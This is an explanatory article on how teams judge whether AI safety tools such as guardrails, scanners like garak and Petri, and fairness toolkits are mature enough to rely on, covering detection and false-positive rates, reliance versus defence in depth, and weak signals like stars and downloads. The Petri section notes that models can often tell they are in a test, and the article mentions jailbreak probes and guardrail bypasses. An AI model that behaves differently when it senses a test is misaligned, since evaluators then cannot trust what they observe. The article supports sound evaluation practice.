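# How practitioners judge whether an AI safety tool is mature enough to rely on

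## What is an AI safety tool, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An AI safety tool is software, or a fixed procedure, that people use to find, block, monitor or document harmful behaviour by an AI system. Most companies that build products on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) get the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Mistral, connect it to their own data and customers, and add tools to catch harmful behaviour that the model's training does not prevent. Installing such a tool can take a single command, but judging whether it is mature, meaning dependable enough to build on, is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the overall effectiveness of current safeguards as uncertain, and attributes this partly to a shortage of shared methods for assessing how mature safeguards are and how they perform in real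 use. Formal maturity models, which rate a technology or an organisation on a series of named levels, are one attempt to provide such methods.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has an LLM support assistant that answers questions about orders, returns and refunds. It handles one million messages a month. About one in a thousand is harmful, such as abuse or an attempt to trick the assistant into revealing somebody else's address. The shop's engineers have to choose between several guardrails.

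### Guardrails

A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the model is in use and can block or flag them. Many guardrails are themselves models. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes them as dedicated classifiers that compare prompts and responses with a safety policy, before or after the main model answers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which checks whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether the reply is unsafe given that request. For example, if a customer asks for a neighbour's address and the assistant declines, only the request is unsafe.

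Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a hosted service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can do both jobs. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service first checks the incoming message against every policy the team has configured. If the message breaks one, the user gets a fixed "blocked" message and the service discards the model's run. Otherwise, the service also checks the model's reply, then passes it on unchanged, replaces it, or masks the sensitive parts. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists filters for hate, violence and other harmful content, for topics and words the team chooses, for personal data, and for replies that depart from the source documents. The shop could use that last filter to catch an assistant that invents a refund rule.

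Other guardrails are models that a team can download and run itself. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the team's written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends it when a policy changes often or when a team lacks the examples to train its own classifier. Shieldstral, a smaller model described in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), takes a yes/no question in plain language, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text or image to judge. It returns a score for the probability of "yes", and the team chooses the score at which to block content.

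A guardrail fails when it lets a harmful message through. It also fails, less visibly, when it blocks a harmless one. Two rates measure these errors:

- The **detection rate** is the share of harmful items that a tool flags.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that a tool wrongly flags.

Published tests often use other terms. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports recall, which is the detection rate, and specificity, which is the share of safe content that a guardrail allows. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

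Suppose one of the shop's candidates has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. (Both figures are made up.) A month of traffic then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only about one flagged message in twelve is harmful, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. Even a 1% false-positive rate means more than 300 wrongly blocked messages a day.

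A team can usually lower one error only by accepting more of the other. With Shieldstral, it does this by moving the blocking score up or down. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with two variants for this purpose. The Defensive variant catches more by counting borderline content as unsafe, while the Permissive variant blocks less by counting the same content as safe. Which error is worse depends on the product. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 such models, treats a missed harmful item as the greater risk. The best detection rate it found was 83.97%, so even that model missed roughly one harmful item in six. The test items include violence, threats and self-harm, for which that ranking is easy to accept, but a shop whose harmful messages are mostly insults might reasonably worry more about blocking a customer who is trying to report a broken kettle.

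### Test tools

A test tool sends a model trial inputs, before or after release, and scores the answers. It gives the team a report but doesn't block anything, so any protection comes from what the team does next.

The scanner garak is a free example. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, each a set of prompts meant to provoke a particular kind of failure, such as leaking data or obeying instructions hidden in encoded text. The team runs garak on a bare model or on a whole application, including its guardrails. A detector then checks every response for that failure, and garak prints a line of results for each probe and detector. A result of 840/840 means that the detector found no failure in any of the 840 responses, which come from 168 prompts at the default of five responses per prompt.

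*Inspect* is a more general framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The user supplies a dataset, typically a table with a column of inputs and a column of correct answers or grading guidance. A component called a solver runs the model on the inputs, and a scorer grades the outputs, sometimes with the help of another model. The shop could write a few hundred customer questions with the answers a good human agent would give, or start from the more than 200 ready-made evaluations that the institute offers with the framework.

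Petri uses an "auditor" model instead of a fixed list of prompts. The auditor acts out a scenario with the model under test over several turns, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. The user provides a seed, which is a short instruction describing the scenario. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

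A test tool typically fails by missing a flaw. Sometimes this happens because no probe or question covers the case. A general-purpose scanner, for example, would not normally include a probe for the shop's own refund rules. Petri can also fail because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a model can often tell from artificial details that it is in a test. The researcher then no longer learns how the model behaves in general. An add-on to Petri is meant to fix this by running the tests inside the software that surrounds the model in real use. A clean report looks the same to the team whether the model has no flaw or the test missed one.

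### Responsible AI toolkits

A responsible AI toolkit is software, a template or a workshop guide meant to make developers address fairness, transparency or accountability. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, two well-known software toolkits, use a model's decisions and data on each affected person's group to measure how differently the model treats the groups. Other toolkits contain little or no code. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington is for people who want to work out which automated systems deserve scrutiny and what harm to look for. Its users draw on their own time and knowledge to produce a list of concerns.

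The boundaries of this category are unclear. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for auditing AI systems, where a tool is any software, service, framework or other artefact that helps with an audit. It also draws on interviews with 35 practitioners. Tools for evaluating systems and managing standards were plentiful, while tools for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for changes were much less common.

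That imbalance matters because of how these toolkits fail. Say the shop's team fills in an impact assessment template and writes, truthfully, that customers with weak English may get worse answers. If it then files the document and releases the assistant unchanged, the assessment is complete but hasn't helped any customers. Ojewale and colleagues warn of a worse result, "audit washing", in which an audit gives false assurance. The software can mislead too. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, cite research showing that many tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, use faulty or discredited metrics. After reviewing evaluations of responsible AI tools, Berman and colleagues called for more work on whether the tools are effective.

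### Reliance

A team relies on a tool when it drops or weakens another protection because the tool is there. Suppose a shop has two employees who read a sample of conversations every day, and a rule that a person must approve any large refund. If the shop adds a guardrail and keeps both protections, it uses the guardrail without relying on it. If a manager then cancels the daily reading, thinking the guardrail makes it unnecessary, the shop relies on the guardrail.

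The difference shows when the guardrail fails, as it does for 100 harmful messages a month in the table above. If the two employees would have caught 40 of those, cancelling their work raises the number that nobody catches from 60 to 100, although the guardrail works as well as before. Relying on a tool means removing or weakening other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite strategy, defence in depth, in which developers place several imperfect safeguards in sequence so that one may work where another fails.

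Relying on a tool can still make sense, because staff time costs money and a tool that never lets a team stop doing something else only adds to its costs. OpenAI relies on tools in this sense inside its own products. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers flag relevant content, and a slower reasoning model reviews only what they flag. The reasoning model never reviews content that the classifiers miss, which is a good reason to tune them for a high detection rate, as OpenAI does.

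Teams can also rely on test tools and toolkits, for example by skipping manual testing because a scanner found no problems, or skipping an outside review because an assessment form is complete. A team may also keep relying on a tool after its evidence for doing so is out of date. AWS periodically updates the models underneath its guardrails, applies the updates automatically, and advises customers to keep testing. A team that tested its guardrail in January and dismissed its reviewers in February may by June depend on a filter it has never tested. *Safety Reconstructed* calls content moderation a "load-bearing" part of the LLM stack. The term is apt because removing one safeguard puts more load on the others, so a team should first check that they can carry it.

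### From usability to risk reduction

When engineers say that a tool "works", they may be referring to any of five properties, and a tool can have each one without having the next. The shop's guardrail can illustrate all five.

**Usability** is how easily a team can install, configure and run the tool. **Adoption** is how widely teams use it. A guardrail with a clear manual and a one-line installation is usable on the day of its release, even though it has no users yet.

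**Efficacy** is how well the tool does its task in a controlled test. A widely adopted tool can have poor efficacy. For example, ten thousand companies might run a guardrail because it came with their cloud account, yet it might flag only a third of the harmful messages in a test on labelled messages.

**Effectiveness** is how far using the tool causes the desired outcome in a real setting. The guardrail could flag 95% of harmful messages in an English-language test and still be less effective in the shop than that score suggests. Half of the shop's customers might write in Polish, or the shop might set the guardrail to flag rather than block messages and have nobody read the flags. The guardrail might also block only messages that the assistant would have refused anyway, so the count of blocked messages would rise without changing the customers' experience. François and colleagues argue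 that nobody can give assurance of an AI system's safety without considering its intended use.

**Risk reduction** is the fall in expected harm, in likelihood or severity, that is due to the tool. The reference to severity is what separates it from effectiveness. Say that without a guardrail 200 bad replies a month reach customers. Of these, 195 are merely rude, and each does one unit of harm. The other five disclose a customer's home address, and each does 1,000 units. The expected harm is

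195 × 1 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,195 units a month.

Now the guardrail stops 190 of the rude replies and none of the disclosures. The number of bad replies falls by 95%, from 200 to 10, so the guardrail is very effective if the shop's aim was fewer bad replies. But the expected harm falls by less than 4%, to 5,005 units.

Reliance can turn even that small gain into a loss. Suppose the shop's two employees had been stopping three further disclosures a month before they reached anyone, and the shop ends their work because the guardrail's numbers look good. Eight disclosures a month would then get out instead of five. Expected harm would rise to 8,005 units, well above its level before the shop bought the guardrail, even though the number of bad replies would still be down by more than 90%.

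### What the team can see

The shop cannot observe how much a tool reduces risk before choosing it, so it has to judge by four kinds of evidence that are visible from outside.

The signs of adoption are stars on a code-sharing site, download counts, other projects that depend on the tool, and the names of customers. When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, a company with a widely used open-source test tool, it said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust the company's tools. Documentation is the makers' written account of how a tool works, how to set it up and where it falls short. Integrations are ready-made connections to other software. For example, garak connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and many others. Measured performance means test results, such as a detection rate on a public dataset. Vendors often present several of these kinds of evidence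 together. On its product page for Bedrock Guardrails, AWS names Remitly and KONE as customers and says that the service helps to block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content.

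## What do engineering teams look at when they choose a tool?

Most research on how engineers choose tools concerns ordinary software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that a team builds into its own product. Few researchers have asked firms why they picked one guardrail or test tool over another, so much of the picture for guardrails is inferred from libraries. The inference is reasonable up to a point, because engineers find garak as they would any other free package, on a page with instructions, a star count and a list of recent changes. But an engineer sees no sign that a guardrail has missed a harmful message, whereas somebody soon notices a wrong date from a date-formatting library. Habits that help engineers choose such libraries may therefore serve them badly when they choose guardrails.

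### What developers say and what they install

In *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022) compared developers' stated preferences with their actual choices on npm, a registry of more than a million packages for the programming language JavaScript. They identified about a thousand developers whose work depended on the most npm packages, since these developers had presumably chosen many packages. They reached 895 by email, and 118 answered. Each rated 17 factors from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

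In the second half of the study, the researchers looked at packages instead of opinions. They started with packages that more than 100 other packages depend on, called the top fifth "highly selected", and compared it with the bottom fifth. After they removed packages with missing data, 2,527 remained. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how likely a package is to be in the top group given its downloads, stars and other factors. The last column below gives each factor's Wald statistic. A larger value means stronger evidence that the factor helps separate the two groups after accounting for the other factors.

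| Factor | Developers' mean rating (1–5) | Wald statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 4.64 | 11.61 |
| Downloads | 4.30 | 63.00 |
| Stars | 3.97 | 24.21 |
| Known vulnerabilities | 3.70 | 16.47 |
| Release frequency | 3.48 | 2.32 (not significant) |
| Closed issues (resolved bug reports and requests) | 3.29 | 17.62 |
| Licence | 3.26 | 1.68 (not significant) |
| Test code | 3.14 | 4.62 |
| Badges | 2.25 | 12.21 |

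What developers say matches what they do on popularity, but not on badges, which are small images on a project's page showing, for example, that its latest build succeeded. Developers rated badges second from last, but the number of badges was the fifth-strongest factor in the regression. Perhaps badges sway developers more than they realise, or perhaps the people who maintain popular packages also like adding badges. We can't tell which from the regression.

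Developers said that they avoid vulnerable packages, yet packages with a higher share of vulnerable versions were more likely to be in the top group. This may be because people search hardest for flaws in widely used software, so the number of known flaws partly reflects how closely people have looked. Similarly, a guardrail with several published bypasses may be worse than its rivals, or researchers may just have attacked it more.

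The large figure for downloads needs the most care. The regression predicts how many other packages depend on a package, and npm's download counts include the automatic downloads triggered whenever somebody installs one of those dependents. Having many dependents therefore raises a package's download count. The survey is better evidence that developers care about download counts, though it records only what they believe about themselves. The model as a whole also leaves much unexplained, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

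None of the 17 factors measures how well a package does its job. Mujahid and colleagues chose factors that a developer can easily observe from outside, and their regression measures documentation only by the length of the package's introductory file.

### Maturity, adoption and trust

For *Selecting Third-Party Libraries* (2020), Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at 11 companies about libraries they had recently chosen. They drew 26 factors from the answers and asked 115 other people to rate how influential each one was. "Maturity and stability" ranked first, with 62% calling it highly influential and nobody saying it had no influence. Usability (55%) and documentation (51%) ranked next, well ahead of security (39%) and popularity (30%).

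But the interviewees had no standard way of measuring maturity. One counted the bugs in each release, others looked for "momentum", and another counted how many projects depend on the library, taking a high number as a possible sign of stability. So popularity may matter more than its 30% suggests, because some developers use it to judge the factor they rank first. How well tested a library is came much lower, with 11% calling it highly influential and 18% saying it had no influence. One engineer said that checking for security vulnerabilities is important but that he doesn't do it up front, and another described his team's decisions as "more based on emotions".

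This is less reckless than it sounds for an ordinary library, because many of the interviewees build a prototype before they commit, and a prototype quickly shows whether a library fits the rest of the software. It shows much less about a guardrail. If an engineer at the online shop tests a guardrail with ten abusive messages, one that detects only 80% of such messages would still catch all ten about one time in nine.

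Jansen (2021), in *TrustSECO*, interviewed 12 engineers, mostly at Dutch organisations, and found that their reasons for adopting a package differed from their reasons for trusting it. Nine of the 12 mentioned documentation as a reason to adopt, but only three as a reason to trust. Six mentioned compatibility with their existing software as a reason to adopt, and none as a reason to trust. The number of users mattered for both, with five engineers naming it as a reason to adopt and six as a reason to trust. They argued that a widely used package has in effect been tested, because somebody would have run into any serious bug and reported it.

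That argument depends on users noticing failures, which is less likely with guardrails than with date libraries. If ten thousand shops run the same guardrail and none of them reads the messages it lets through, their experience is very little evidence of its detection rate. They would notice false positives sooner, since blocked customers complain. A large user base is thus better evidence that a guardrail is tolerable than that it catches much. Star counts are even weaker evidence, since a project can buy fake stars.

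Few teams have a procedure that would correct for this. Only three of Jansen's 12 engineers had a formal one, including one engineer at a bank and one at the Ministry of Defence. The rest mostly discussed the choice with colleagues, and one said that "we just do what we think is right". Twelve people are too few to estimate how common formal procedures are. Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb (2024), who interviewed 24 professionals for *How do people decide?*, also thought that researchers knew relatively little about the selection process, despite all the work on the factors involved.

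### AI safety tools

The closest thing to a survey of buyers comes from the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and other organisations. Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected 110 responses from its members on the state of AI trust and safety in 2024, about half of them from enterprises. Respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10, and gave legal, regulatory and customer-satisfaction reasons, in that order. They did not trust the available benchmarks. Their most common request was for better safety evaluations, followed by automated red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and better guardrails.

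Members of such an alliance probably care more about safety than most firms, and staff at Meta and IBM, which both make guardrails, helped write up the results. The distrust of benchmarks is still informative, because it comes from people who have reason to use them. Most teams that doubt published test results have to rely instead on the adoption signals they already use for libraries, what their own staff know, or their own trials.

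*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on LLMs, at organisations ranging from fewer than five staff to more than 500. The interviews covered how teams evaluate whole products, which is broader than choosing a guardrail. Twelve interviewees began with "vibe checks", informal trials that they judged by feel. Several consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, in one case to "narrow down my search", but none ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on the finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes.

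Having more resources doesn't seem to solve this problem. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

One of the 19 worked on content moderation, which is the job closest to a guardrail's. Her team reported only the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number" for colleagues who didn't know what an F1 score was. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. It depends heavily on how common harmful items are in the test. The shop's candidate guardrail has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its F1 is 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but 0.15 on the shop's own traffic, where one message in a thousand is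 harmful. Two guardrails that perform equally well may therefore get different F1 scores if their test sets contain different shares of harmful messages.

Even good results may not lead to a decision. The study's title refers to teams that had evaluation data but couldn't use it to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the component that looks up documents. A guardrail adds another possible cause. If the shop's assistant answers a customer rudely, the team has to work out whether to change the guardrail's threshold, the instructions or the model.

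Researchers have studied users of fairness toolkits for longer. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reviews this work, including interviews with 20 machine learning practitioners about toolkits such as Aequitas and with 33 practitioners on ten teams about how they assess fairness. It reports that there is a gap between what the toolkits offer and what practitioners need, and that beginners have difficulty with them. In much of the early research, people recalled their experiences or reviewed results that researchers had prepared. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) was the first study to have practitioners learn a toolkit and use it for a task.

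These studies help explain why people might give up on a toolkit, but offer little evidence on how a team picks one from several. The research also has a gap on maintenance, which 44% of Larios Vargas and colleagues' respondents called highly influential. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) reports no known earlier research on the use and maintenance of open-source fairness tools as a group.

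### Four roles, four kinds of evidence

In a larger company the engineer is rarely the only person who has to say yes. At the online shop, four people might ask quite different questions about the same guardrail:

| Role | Typical question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Can we connect it to the assistant this week? | Documentation, a working example, a fast response |
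| Security reviewer | Can an attacker get around it, and where do customers' messages go? | Attack tests, a description of data flows |
| Purchasing department | Will the supplier still exist in three years? | Company records, funding, contract terms |
| Compliance officer | What could we show a regulator after a failure? | Test records, a list of known gaps, a plan for failures |

Interviewees told Larios Vargas and colleagues that a developer usually makes the first proposal, and an architect or technical lead steps in when the choice looks risky. At one bank a security team inspects every new library, and project managers sometimes give their view on costs. In the survey, 30% rated the development team's opinion as highly influential, compared with 7% for customers, 4% for other teams and 3% for managers. But more than three-quarters of the respondents were developers, architects or technical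 leads, who may underrate other people's influence.

Security reviewers can use *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a buyers' guide to red-teaming services and test tools from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. In it, OWASP lists green and red flags and asks buyers to consider whether a supplier's threat models are realistic and its evaluations rigorous. One aim is to separate serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings, which try a stock set of prompts known to get models to break their rules. Many buyers struggle to tell the two apart, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026).

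A test tool limits what a team can find. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but hinder them if they plan to talk their way past the staff. If the tools don't match what the bank most needs to protect, a test that finds no problems gives it false confidence.

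F5's security guidance, *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, goes further. It tells firms to demand independent validation before they buy, to repeat it afterwards, and to treat a supplier's resistance to meaningful testing as a sign of immaturity. The guidance is based on a white paper that NSS Labs, a company known for testing security products, published with AWS, F5 and Microsoft in March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *New AI Security Mandate* (2026). NSS Labs has an interest in more testing, but the advice is sound, and it is the only criterion here by which a popular tool could be judged immature.

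Purchasing departments start with different questions. In TrustAtlas' *Vendor AI Evaluation Checklist*, an unsigned template, the buyer names a procurement lead and a security reviewer, and the product ends up approved, conditional or rejected. The first questions are whether the supplier is a verifiable legal entity, whether it has been in business for a set number of years or has credible funding and leadership, and whether the product has left beta. These questions are sensible, since a guardrail will soon be out of date if its maker goes bankrupt, but a guardrail that misses half of all harmful messages could pass all of them.

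Purchasing can also take the choice away from engineers. In a survey of security leaders that the Cloud Security Alliance summarised, 93% preferred to buy new security capabilities as part of a broader platform rather than as single products. Suppliers have been preparing for such customers. Wavestone's *GenAI Guardrails* describes how large security firms spent 2025 buying specialist start-ups. Check Point bought Lakera, for example, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. A company that already uses one of these platforms may get a guardrail with its next renewal without anyone comparing it with the alternatives.

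Compliance officers care less about the average message than about one that could lead to a lawsuit. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, propose four questions for the technical team: which risks the guardrails leave out, whether they behave consistently, what shows that they are reliable, and what happens if one fails. They point out that plausible but wrong financial advice, or a decision that disadvantages a protected group, can create legal liability without containing any word a filter would catch. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, and they are rather dismissive of guardrails, which they say rely largely on cheap methods such as word filters, though some current guardrails, like gpt-oss-safeguard, reason about a written policy. The four questions are still the best in any of these guides, because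 the third calls for evidence of reliability, which neither popularity nor documentation can provide.

When four people split the decision, each can do their job without anyone measuring how many of the shop's harmful messages the guardrail catches. The engineer may assume that security has tested the guardrail, when security has checked only where the data goes. Purchasing sees two signatures and approves the contract, and compliance files the supplier's own test report.

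### When a coding assistant chooses

Engineers now leave part of the choice to coding assistants, which are LLMs that write and edit software on request. An engineer at the shop can ask one to add a safety filter to the support assistant and accept whichever filter the coding assistant installs.

Early studies found that the models favored established libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python programming tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. The models also added popular libraries where they weren't needed. They used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does without it. They never used Polars, a newer rival to the data library pandas, although Polars was gaining GitHub stars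 twice as fast. The researchers identified neglected libraries by their star growth, so the results show that the models preferred established libraries to fashionable ones, but not necessarily to better ones.

Asking the model for advice first didn't help much. When Twist and colleagues asked the model which programming language suited a project, its top recommendation matched the language it then used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

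Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, found a similar pattern when they gave six models 112 real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The outside libraries the models chose had a median of 6,962 stars and a median age of 95 months (almost eight years). No tool built for today's chatbots is that old. If the same preference carries over to guardrails, it would favour the earliest ones, which have had the most time to accumulate mentions in the models' training data.

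All of these models are now well out of date, and they were answering isolated questions. Coding agents, which work inside an existing project, behave differently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five such agents had proposed to public software projects. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, a far wider range than in the earlier experiments. But only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency, so in an established codebase people had usually made the choice before the agent started work. The agent has more influence over the choice in a new project, and a support assistant is often built as a new project.

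Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested that kind of open choice by giving Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 prompts in four types of project, without naming any tool. In some categories the agent nearly always picked the same product. Amplifying's *Tech Directory* of the results shows the payment service Stripe with 64 of 70 picks. Overall, though, the agent's most common single answer was to write the feature itself, which it did at least sometimes in 12 of the 20 categories. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, wrote their own code even more often when Amplifying repeated the prompts. Amplifying has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tool makers measurements of how often coding agents choose their products (Amplifying, 2026).

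Guardrails differ from payments, and a model may be more cautious about writing its own safety filter than its own settings page. If it isn't, the shop could end up with a guardrail that has no GitHub stars, no other users and no published test results, and the team could find out whether it works only by testing it.

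## What do popularity, documentation and integrations show about a tool?

If the online shop uses a guardrail that a coding assistant wrote this morning, the shop has no stars, downloads or manual to judge it by. These signs reflect attention, installations and the care somebody took over the manual, but they don't measure how many harmful messages a guardrail catches. They are better guides to whether a tool will survive and how quickly somebody will fix it when it breaks.

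### Stars

Starring a tool on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, takes one click. Shen and Sood note in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) that some people use stars as bookmarks and others use them to show approval or support. Stars therefore measure attention rather than use. People can star a guardrail without installing it, and few remove their star when they stop using a tool.

People also sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026) searched for stars that people had bought, swapped or given for a reward. Their detector, StarScout, looked for two patterns in the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars.

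StarScout looks for two patterns that suggest a project's GitHub stars are fake. The first is a throwaway account that stars a single project, does at most one other thing on GitHub that day, and then goes quiet. Many real users also sign up, star one project and lose interest, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless a project has at least 50 of them. The second is a group of accounts that keep starring the same projects at about the same time. This can happen because a seller who controls a few hundred accounts has to reuse them and deliver stars on schedule. StarScout flags any group of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days.

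The first pattern yielded about 1.06 million suspected fake stars and the second 4.93 million, together the six million in the paper's title. Having fake stars doesn't prove that a project bought them, because sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. For this reason, He and colleagues kept only projects that had gained more than 50 fake stars in one month, where those made up over half of that month's new stars and fake stars made up more than 10% of the project's stars overall. That left 18,617 projects and 3.81 million stars.

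Nobody has a complete list of fake stars to check these results against, but StarScout found 81% of the 847 projects in one known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Deletion doesn't prove that a project's stars were fake, but a gap that large is hard to explain if StarScout was mostly flagging projects with real stars.

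Most of the deleted projects had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and probably installed malware instead. The researchers also read the introductory files of 580 projects that were still online and found that about 23% were spam or phishing. The largest group of apparently legitimate projects, at 17%, concerned AI and language models, the field that includes guardrails.

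The shop is still unlikely to install a complete fake. Only 229 of the 18,617 projects linked to a package in a public registry, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Socket, a security company that added the detector to its product, raised alerts for 283 of two million inventories of its customers' software. The shop is more likely to come across a genuine product with an inflated star count, since start-ups know that some investors look at stars.

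Bought stars don't seem to bring many real ones. He and colleagues modelled how the stars a project gained in one month related to the real stars it gained later:

| A 1% rise this month in | Real stars next month | The month after | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

These are correlations. Makers who buy stars may also neglect their software, which would produce the negative figure even if nobody noticed the stars were fake.

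Shen and Sood avoided that problem by running an experiment. They randomly picked 100 of 622 new Python packages. Acquaintances starred all 100, and the researchers bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. Compared with the untreated packages, the median package gained 19 more stars if only acquaintances had starred it and 69 more if it also had bought stars. Over the following months, the added stars had no detectable effect on downloads or any other activity.

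This is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which developers say that stars matter to them. Developers may glance at the star count but decide on other grounds, or 69 stars may be too few to sway them. Shen and Sood kept the number small for ethical reasons and can't rule out that a bigger campaign would work. If the stars are real, the shop can infer that many more people have heard of a guardrail with 20,000 stars than of one with 200.

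### Downloads

A download is closer to use than a star is, because a package has to be downloaded before it can run. But many downloads are automatic. Most software teams have a pipeline that rebuilds and tests their product whenever somebody changes the code, often on a clean machine that has to download everything again. If the shop's engineers make 50 changes a day and each change starts four test jobs, their guardrail could gain 200 downloads a day, or 6,000 a month, even though only one team decided to use it. Download counts can also understate use, since a bank that keeps its own copy of a package for 500 developers may show up as a single download.

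LiteLLM shows how large installation counts can get. It is an AI gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the models they call, and lets the company control and record the traffic. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in April by the Python Package Index, the main registry for Python software, systems install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week. That is roughly 1,700 times a minute, far too often for each installation to be an engineer's decision to use it.

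A security incident showed how little choice some of those installations involve. In March 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for two hours and 32 minutes. In those 152 minutes, systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. Dividing 780 by the usual 1,700 gives 46%. So in nearly half of all installations nobody had specified a version, and the system simply took the newest one. (PyPI's own estimate is 40–50%.)

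Bundling can raise the count further, because installing a package also downloads the packages it depends on. If a popular framework for building chatbots made a guardrail a dependency, the guardrail's downloads would quickly rise, even if most of the framework's users never turned the guardrail on.

Low download counts are also hard to interpret, because mirrors, which keep spare copies of a registry, and bots that analyse software download packages in bulk. *SpellBound* (2020) found that most packages on PyPI and npm had fewer than 350 downloads a week. A new guardrail with 200 weekly downloads may therefore have hardly any users.

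Analysts can remove some of this noise, because PyPI's logs record which program made each download. Shen and Sood used these records to remove known bots before counting. But in their second experiment, they wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and its downloads were counted as human. The inflated counts brought no detectable increase in later downloads, so a tool's maker may gain little from inflating them. Still, it is easy enough to do that a buyer shouldn't treat a few thousand downloads as proof that people use a tool.

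A composite popularity score adds no evidence beyond the measures it combines. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) describes the one that npm used to sort search results. The score was a weighted sum of stars, forks (copies of a project made in order to change it), subscribers, contributors, downloads, growth in downloads and dependent packages. An engineer who checks a package's stars, downloads and popularity rank therefore counts the stars and downloads twice.

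### Documentation

A guardrail's documentation contains instructions for installing, connecting and configuring it, along with a statement of its tested limits. That statement covers what the makers tested, on which data, and where the guardrail failed. Good instructions usually mean a quick installation and suggest that the makers care about their users, but only the statement of limits is evidence of how well the guardrail works.

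Suppose the shop is comparing two guardrails. The first has a handsome website with 40 pages of instructions, an example for every popular framework, and a promise of "industry-leading accuracy". The second has two pages, which give the results of a test on 5,000 English and 500 Polish messages. The guardrail had a detection rate of 91% in English and 62% in Polish, and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The pages also state that it often misses insults spelled with digits and that nobody has tested it on images. Only the second guardrail's documentation would help the shop decide, even though the product looks weaker, because the engineers can learn from it that they need something else for customers who write in Polish.

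The example also shows why makers have little incentive to publish their limits. A maker who tests Polish and reports 62% looks worse than one who never tested it. Marketing figures usually give a best case instead. AWS, for example, says its guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, but a buyer still needs to know which content that figure covers, at what false-positive rate, and how far below 88% the other results were.

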